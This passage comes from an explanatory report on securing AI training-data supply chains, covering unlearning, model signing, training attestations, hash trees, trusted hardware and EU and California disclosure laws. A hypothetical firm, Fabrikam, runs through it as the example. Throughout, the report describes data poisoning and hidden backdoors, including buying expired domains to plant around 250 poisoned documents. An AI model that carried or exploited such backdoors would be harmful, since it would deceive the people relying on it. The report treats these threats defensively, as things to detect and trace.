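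*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *w*<sub>*t*</sub> − η*g*(*w*<sub>*t*</sub>, *e*<sub>*t*</sub>).

At each training step, the program takes an example, works out which change to the weights would increase the error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. A developer who had recorded the step caused by a bad example could reverse it. But every later step began from weights that the bad example had already moved, so those steps are slightly wrong too. To remove the example's influence with certainty, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw it and train again without it.

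Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of training data from a model with less computation than full retraining. One exact method uses the same voting arrangement as the defence against poisoning, so it has to be planned before training. If Fabrikam had trained 20 models on separate parts of its data, it could remove one example by retraining only the model trained on it, with about a twentieth of the computation. This method reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data, and it is hard to use for a large language model.

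The saving disappears if the bad examples are scattered. If 250 of them are spread at random over 20 parts, the chance that a given part contains none is 0.95<sup>250</sup>, or about 3 in a million, so Fabrikam would have to retrain everything. If it had instead grouped the examples by source, a bad batch from one supplier would affect only the part containing that supplier's data. A developer who has provenance records before training can therefore use them to reduce the amount of retraining, as well as to find the fault.

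Approximate methods adjust the finished model, for instance by training it to perform badly on the unwanted examples while preserving its other abilities. They take far less computation than retraining and can stop a model from repeating a customer's address when someone asks for it. Showing that the information is gone is much harder, because tests can miss it and further training can bring it back. To remove a hidden backdoor this way, the developer must first know either the trigger or the poisoned examples.

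Neither attribution nor unlearning yet gives an ordinary user anything like a software update. A developer who had trained on LAION-5B could switch to the cleaned dataset quite easily, but would have to pay for a new training run, and users would have to wait for the new model.

### Trade secrets

Many of the largest AI companies treat their training data and its lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that origin, lineage and country will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models. A company that has spent heavily on finding and cleaning good data has an understandable reason to keep its sources from competitors.

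Keeping data sources secret can also improve security. The attack on expired domains works because the datasets' links are public, so an attacker can see which domains to buy. Secrecy makes this harder, although an attacker can still guess that a large language model will train on Wikipedia.

Friedman and Leiserson reply that the fields should stay even when answers are missing, and that suppliers should record each gap as a "known unknown". They hope that visible gaps and pressure from buyers will gradually make suppliers more open. CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information would make the gaps more informative.

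This reply is sound as a rule for designing the list, but it offers little to someone searching for a faulty dataset, since a search can't match the word "withheld". The internal inventory that a contract could require answers the objection better. If it covered datasets, the supplier could tell customers whether it had used a faulty one without revealing its full list of datasets. Friedman and Leiserson similarly propose that a European company worried about privacy law could ask for an attestation or an outside assessment instead of full details of the data. Secrecy doesn't excuse a supplier from keeping a list. It is a reason to limit who sees the list, though disclosure laws may restrict even that.

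### What carries over, item by item

The table applies these findings to the G7's ten dataset elements.

| Element | Does the SBOM approach carry over? | What the entry can and can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Finds models that may be affected, but not which items they used |
| Description | Partly | Separates training data from test data; a fault in test data calls for a new test, not a new model |
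| Content | Partly | Helps a person judge whether the data suits the task, but is too general for a search |
| Identifier | Yes, for published datasets | Needs a version or date, which the G7 list lacks |
| Hash | Yes, for fixed files | Linked and changing data need a hash for each item |
| Provenance | Partly | Valuable for web and synthetic data, but often missing or impossible to check |
| Statistical properties | Hardly | May reveal ordinary errors, but a few hundred poisoned documents barely change an average |
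| Sensitivity | Yes | Shows which models may have memorised confidential records |
| Dependency relationship | Yes | Finds derived datasets; a link from each model to its data is also necessary |
| Licence | Yes | Works much as it does for software, although a mixed dataset may have many licences |

Fabrikam could fill in all ten entries for its own fraud model, because the sales files come from its own staff. For Notes-8B, it would depend on what Harrow Labs publishes. For a subscribed model, it might have to mark most entries as withheld and ask the provider to search its records whenever a dataset turns out to be faulty.

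## Checking what a supplier says about training data

If Harrow Labs publishes a full list of the training data for Notes-8B, Fabrikam still has to decide whether to believe it. When Nathanson and colleagues designed and tried out a bill of materials for AI, they found that many entries depended on statements by the publisher that nobody else could verify. They recommend recording, with each answer, its source and how much confidence it deserves.

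A record about a model can support three separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What can support it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Labs released this file | A signature over the file's hash | Tampering before Harrow Labs signed |
| This process made the file from these inputs | A signed record made during training | Poison that was already in the inputs |
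| The inputs were sound | Inspection of the data and tests of the model | Poison that nobody recognises |

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) has similar categories: integrity claims about the file, provenance claims about the process, and property claims, which cover any other signed statement, such as a test score. For all three, the customer first decides which signers to trust, then checks the signature, and only then relies on the claim. The customer can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied.

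### Signing a model

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. For Notes-8B, it would work as follows:

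1. Harrow Labs' signing program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
2. The program puts the hashes into a single list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, so the method works for any model format.
4. Fabrikam downloads everything, checks the signature and confirms that the signer is Harrow Labs.
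5. Fabrikam's program computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

Signing the whole list is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from one genuine release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid.

Anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models in Harrow Labs' name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training program proves its identity with a login token and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public record that makes later changes detectable. Fabrikam can still verify the model after the certificate expires. Harrow Labs can watch the log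 for signatures it didn't authorise, which makes it harder for an insider to release a model secretly under the company's name.

The timing of the supplier's signature also matters. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could change it between training and publication. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically as developers upload them, but a signature made at upload can't reveal earlier tampering.

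NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, so signing is practical for a large publisher. Google (2025) says that users can trust a signed model, provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. If a signed model turns out to contain a backdoor, the signature is evidence that the producer released it, so the Coalition for Secure AI goes too far in saying that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

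Signing helps a subscriber much less, because only the provider has the files to check.

### Recording a training run

Two tools made for ordinary software can also record how a model was made. In-toto provides a format for attestations, which are signed statements about a production step. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines for protecting the production process, with levels that show how well a company has secured the platform that builds its software.

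Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list the facts that an in-toto attestation for a training run should contain. An attestation for Notes-8B might look like this:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Output | The hash of the finished weights, `9f2c…e71a` |
| Data | The name, version and hash of each dataset, and how the program sampled from it |
| Code | The exact version of the training program and its configuration |
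| Software | The versions of the libraries and the hash of the system image |
| Training settings | The learning rate, batch size and random seed |
| Hardware | The type of processor and the driver version |
| Run | The start and end times and the hash of the training log |

Notes-8B started from Harrow Base 8B, so its record should also include the base model's hash.

Fabrikam would check that the output hash matches the file it downloaded and that the data hashes match the datasets Harrow Labs named. If an employee had trained the model on an altered copy of a dataset, that copy's hash wouldn't match. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that runs these checks before a model enters a company's systems, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to examine. They have not yet reported any results.

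An attestation is only as reliable as whoever produces it. If it comes from Harrow Labs' own training script, a dishonest developer can make the script list a harmless dataset and train on a different one. SLSA therefore recommends that experts closely examine a few build platforms, and that customers then automatically verify whatever those platforms sign. Using a trusted platform matters more for models than for programs, because training isn't exactly repeatable.

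SLSA doesn't protect customers from a producer that deliberately makes malicious software, and a product's SLSA level doesn't cover the products it was made from. For example, Notes-8B could have an excellent record of its fine-tuning while nobody knows how its base model, Harrow Base 8B, was trained.

These methods are still uncommon for models. According to a summary of an October 2026 conference talk published by OpenSSF (2026), AI models remain outside frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto. The summary lists unsigned models, unverifiable training environments, scattered lineage records and pipeline histories that someone could alter unnoticed. NVIDIA's catalogue does offer signed models, but a signed model can still lack a record of its training.

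### Finding one changed record

An attestation can identify a dataset by a single hash, but if that hash doesn't match, Fabrikam knows only that something has changed. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can show where the change is. A program hashes each record, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

As a toy example of the method, suppose a dataset has four sales, and the hash of a sale of *x* dollars is the remainder when 7*x* is divided by 101. The program combines a left hash *a* and a right hash *b* by taking the remainder when 3*a* + 5*b* is divided by 101. Somebody then changes the third sale from $80 to $800.

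| | Original | Changed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sale 1, $120 | 32 | 32 |
| Sale 2, $340 | 57 | 57 |
| Sale 3, $80 or $800 | 55 | **45** |
| Sale 4, $210 | 56 | 56 |
| Sales 1 and 2 combined | 78 | 78 |
| Sales 3 and 4 combined | 41 | **11** |
| Root | 35 | **87** |

The roots differ, so Fabrikam compares the two hashes below them. The hash for sales 1 and 2 matches, which leaves sales 3 and 4, and one more comparison shows that sale 3 differs. In a dataset of a million records, the same search takes about 20 steps. A real tree uses hashes of 256 bits or more, because with hashes as short as the ones in this example, an attacker could easily find another sale with the same hash.

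A supplier can also use the tree to answer a question about one record without revealing the others. To prove that sale 3 is in the dataset, it sends the hash of sale 4 and the combined hash of sales 1 and 2. Fabrikam hashes sale 3, combines the result with each of these in turn and checks that it gets the published root. For a million records, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the supplier arranges the records in order of their hashes, it can also prove that a record is absent by revealing the two records it would fall between, provided somebody has checked the order.

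The order of records is a problem during training, because developers usually shuffle the data and mix records from several sources. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, handle this with a different construction called a lattice hash, which adds the hashes of the records together:

*H*(*D*) = *h*(*e*<sub>1</sub>) + *h*(*e*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *h*(*e*<sub>*n*</sub>) mod *q*.

Each hash *h*(*e*) is a row of numbers, and the program adds the hashes position by position, modulo *q*. The order of the records doesn't affect the total, so the program can keep a running total for each source during training and compare it with the signed total at the end. It can also remove a record from the total by subtracting its hash. A mismatch doesn't show which record changed, and the program finds it only after the model has trained on that record.

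To save time, Sentry does this work on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains the model. With small batches, checking took 13 percent of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images and 5 percent for a set of texts, compared with 41 and 76 percent on an ordinary processor. Storing a hash and a source for every record added about 5 to 6.5 percent to the size of the datasets. The added time and storage are modest, but the datasets had only about 50,000 and 40,000 records. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the data suppliers' signing systems are secure, and they use totals of only 64 bytes. Shorter totals are quicker to compute but make it easier for an attacker to find altered records that have the same total.

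### A platform that signs for the developer

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that itself writes and signs the training record. The developer uploads data, a model and settings but can't run code on the platform. A worker program trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and produces an in-toto attestation and a signed AI bill of materials. A customer can upload the record for the platform to check its signature, or compare a file with its hash in the record.

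In the tests, training took between 13 seconds and almost 4 minutes, depending on the number of passes through the data. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds each time, which is 2.9 percent of the shortest job and less than 0.2 percent of the longest. Vandendriessche and colleagues call this overhead negligible. That is fair for these jobs, but the timing test varied only the number of passes. Hashing takes longer as datasets and models grow, so the result doesn't show how long producing the record would take for a large language model.

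The developer gives up a lot of freedom in return. The platform supports only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) with the TensorFlow library, and its operators have to approve any new training method. Harrow Labs couldn't use it to train Notes-8B. The guarantees also depend on the platform's software, its operators and a single signing key. Someone who broke out of the container or stole the key could sign a false record. The platform checks that a dataset has the right structure, but a poisoned dataset in the correct format still gets a valid record.

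AIBoMGen covers only the training step. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed statements that cover a model from its data to its use. Each dataset has a statement giving its hash, source, licence and time of access, and another statement groups the datasets used together. The statement about the trained model refers to this group and to the training code, and the statement about the running system refers to the weights, the settings and the code that runs the model. Fabrikam could follow these references from its server back to the original datasets, or from a flawed training library to every model trained with it.

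Safronov and colleagues compare their framework on paper with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX in four situations, but don't measure its speed or storage use. One situation is the detection of poisoned data, which overstates what the method can do, because any poison already in a dataset gets signed with the rest. They concede that "trusted" in their framework doesn't mean secure. They also haven't worked out how to withdraw statements that depend on a dataset later found to be compromised.

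One suggestion for datasets too large to sign in full is to sign hashes of a sample. This is risky, because an attacker who knows which parts are signed can change the others. Hashing everything and letting the customer check a random sample is safer. If an attacker had altered 250 documents, checking a random 1 percent of the dataset would have a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup>, or about 92 percent, of finding at least one of them. Checking 0.1 percent would have only about a 22 percent chance.

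### Proving what a model was trained on

Secure hardware can reduce the need to trust the platform's operator. Confidential computing runs software in a trusted execution environment, which keeps out even the machine's owner and can sign a statement of which software it loaded. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses one to record training. Before the run, the hardware measures the software and confirms that it is the expected version. During the run, another program hashes the inputs and tracks changes to the data, settings and weights. Afterwards, that program signs the record with a key generated inside the protected environment. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a customer can trace a model back through earlier stages.

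In preliminary tests, this slowed training by less than 8 percent. The tests fine-tuned BERT, an older language model with about 110 million weights, and a search-ranking model built on base models with about 2 billion. Models of these sizes are useful for a company's own tools, but training a large language model from scratch is a much bigger job.

The main difficulty at that scale is the hardware. The protected environment in Atlas runs on the main processor, while GPUs do most of the work in large training runs. Spoczynski and colleagues say that supporting GPU attestation is still a challenge, although newer NVIDIA GPUs can protect data during processing. A large run may use thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange weight updates. One unprotected machine could add a harmful update, so the proof has to cover every machine and the connections between them.

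Vandendriessche and colleagues avoided secure hardware because it adds cost, ties users to particular processors and has a history of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from things like timing. Spoczynski and colleagues leave such attacks out of their threat model. The choice between the two designs therefore depends partly on whom Fabrikam is willing to trust, which is the platform's operator with AIBoMGen, or the processor's manufacturer and whoever runs the log with Atlas. Secure hardware is the better choice if the developer trains the model on machines rented from a company it doesn't fully trust.

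An inspector can also check a record by repeating part of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed methods for this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the inspector trains from one checkpoint to the next to see whether the weights come out nearly the same. A model briefly memorises examples it has just seen, and the inspector can use this to help check whether a given example was in the training data.

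Repeating all of the training to check it would take as much computing as the original run. Suppose Harrow Labs saved 1,000 checkpoints and an inspector repeated 20 of the intervals between them. If Harrow Labs had secretly added poisoned data in one interval, the inspector would have a 2 percent chance of choosing it. The inspector also has to accept weights that are close but not identical to the saved ones, which may hide a small change. Harrow Labs would have to show the inspector its data and weights, so it would probably agree to this only for an auditor or a regulator. A zero-knowledge proof could keep them secret, because it proves that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. But producing one takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

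### What the law makes suppliers publish

Most suppliers offer none of this evidence, so a buyer may have to start with what the law requires suppliers to disclose. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. This duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of models released before then have until August 2, 2027. The Act lets the Commission enforce the duty, including with fines, from August 2, 2026. The duty extends to open-source models, so it can cover models a buyer downloads as well as those it subscribes to.

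California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. It covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offered to the public in the state. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so the vendor of Fabrikam's accounting assistant may have to publish its own summary, in addition to the one from the company that supplies its model. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement depends on more general laws, such as California's rules on unfair competition. In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force developers to give up trade secrets.

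The table compares the two laws with what Fabrikam would need for its threat model.

| What Fabrikam needs | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of public datasets | Large ones | Sources or owners, in summary form |
| Websites that supplied text | The top 10 percent of domains by amount of content; fewer for small companies | No list required |
| Dates of collection | Yes, for web data | Yes |
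| Parent model | Yes, if the model is a modified version of another general-purpose model | Not required |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Named if they are on the market | Only whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Cleaning of the data | Measures on copyright and illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Hashes or signatures | Not required | Not required |

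The EU summary is more useful than an AB 2013 disclosure for finding a faulty dataset. If LAION-5B made up a large part of Harrow Labs' training data, the summary would have to name it, and Fabrikam could search for that name. The summary also covers the parent model and the sources of synthetic data, which is some of the lineage that bills of materials often lack. An AB 2013 disclosure might give Fabrikam the same information, but a vaguer one could also comply.

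Neither law reveals much about deliberate poisoning. Suppose Harrow Labs collected text from 2 million domains. The summary would list only the largest 200,000, or as few as 1,000 if Harrow Labs counts as a small company. If an attacker bought a forgotten domain and planted 250 documents there, the summary would probably omit it. Lawmakers designed the summary mainly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and the largest domains are a sensible place to check whether a large publisher's articles were used.

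The summaries are also the supplier's own statements. Without a hash, Fabrikam can't tell which version of a dataset Harrow Labs used, or whether the summary describes the file Fabrikam downloaded. Fabrikam can use the summary to decide what to ask about, and can cover what it leaves out in the contract.

For example, Fabrikam could ask for a signed training record that contains the root of a hash tree over the data, with the documents sorted by hash. Harrow Labs could keep the data secret. If researchers later published a poisoned document, Harrow Labs could prove with a few dozen hashes whether that exact document was in the tree. A copy with one extra space would have a different hash, so Fabrikam should also ask Harrow Labs to search its data for near-copies.
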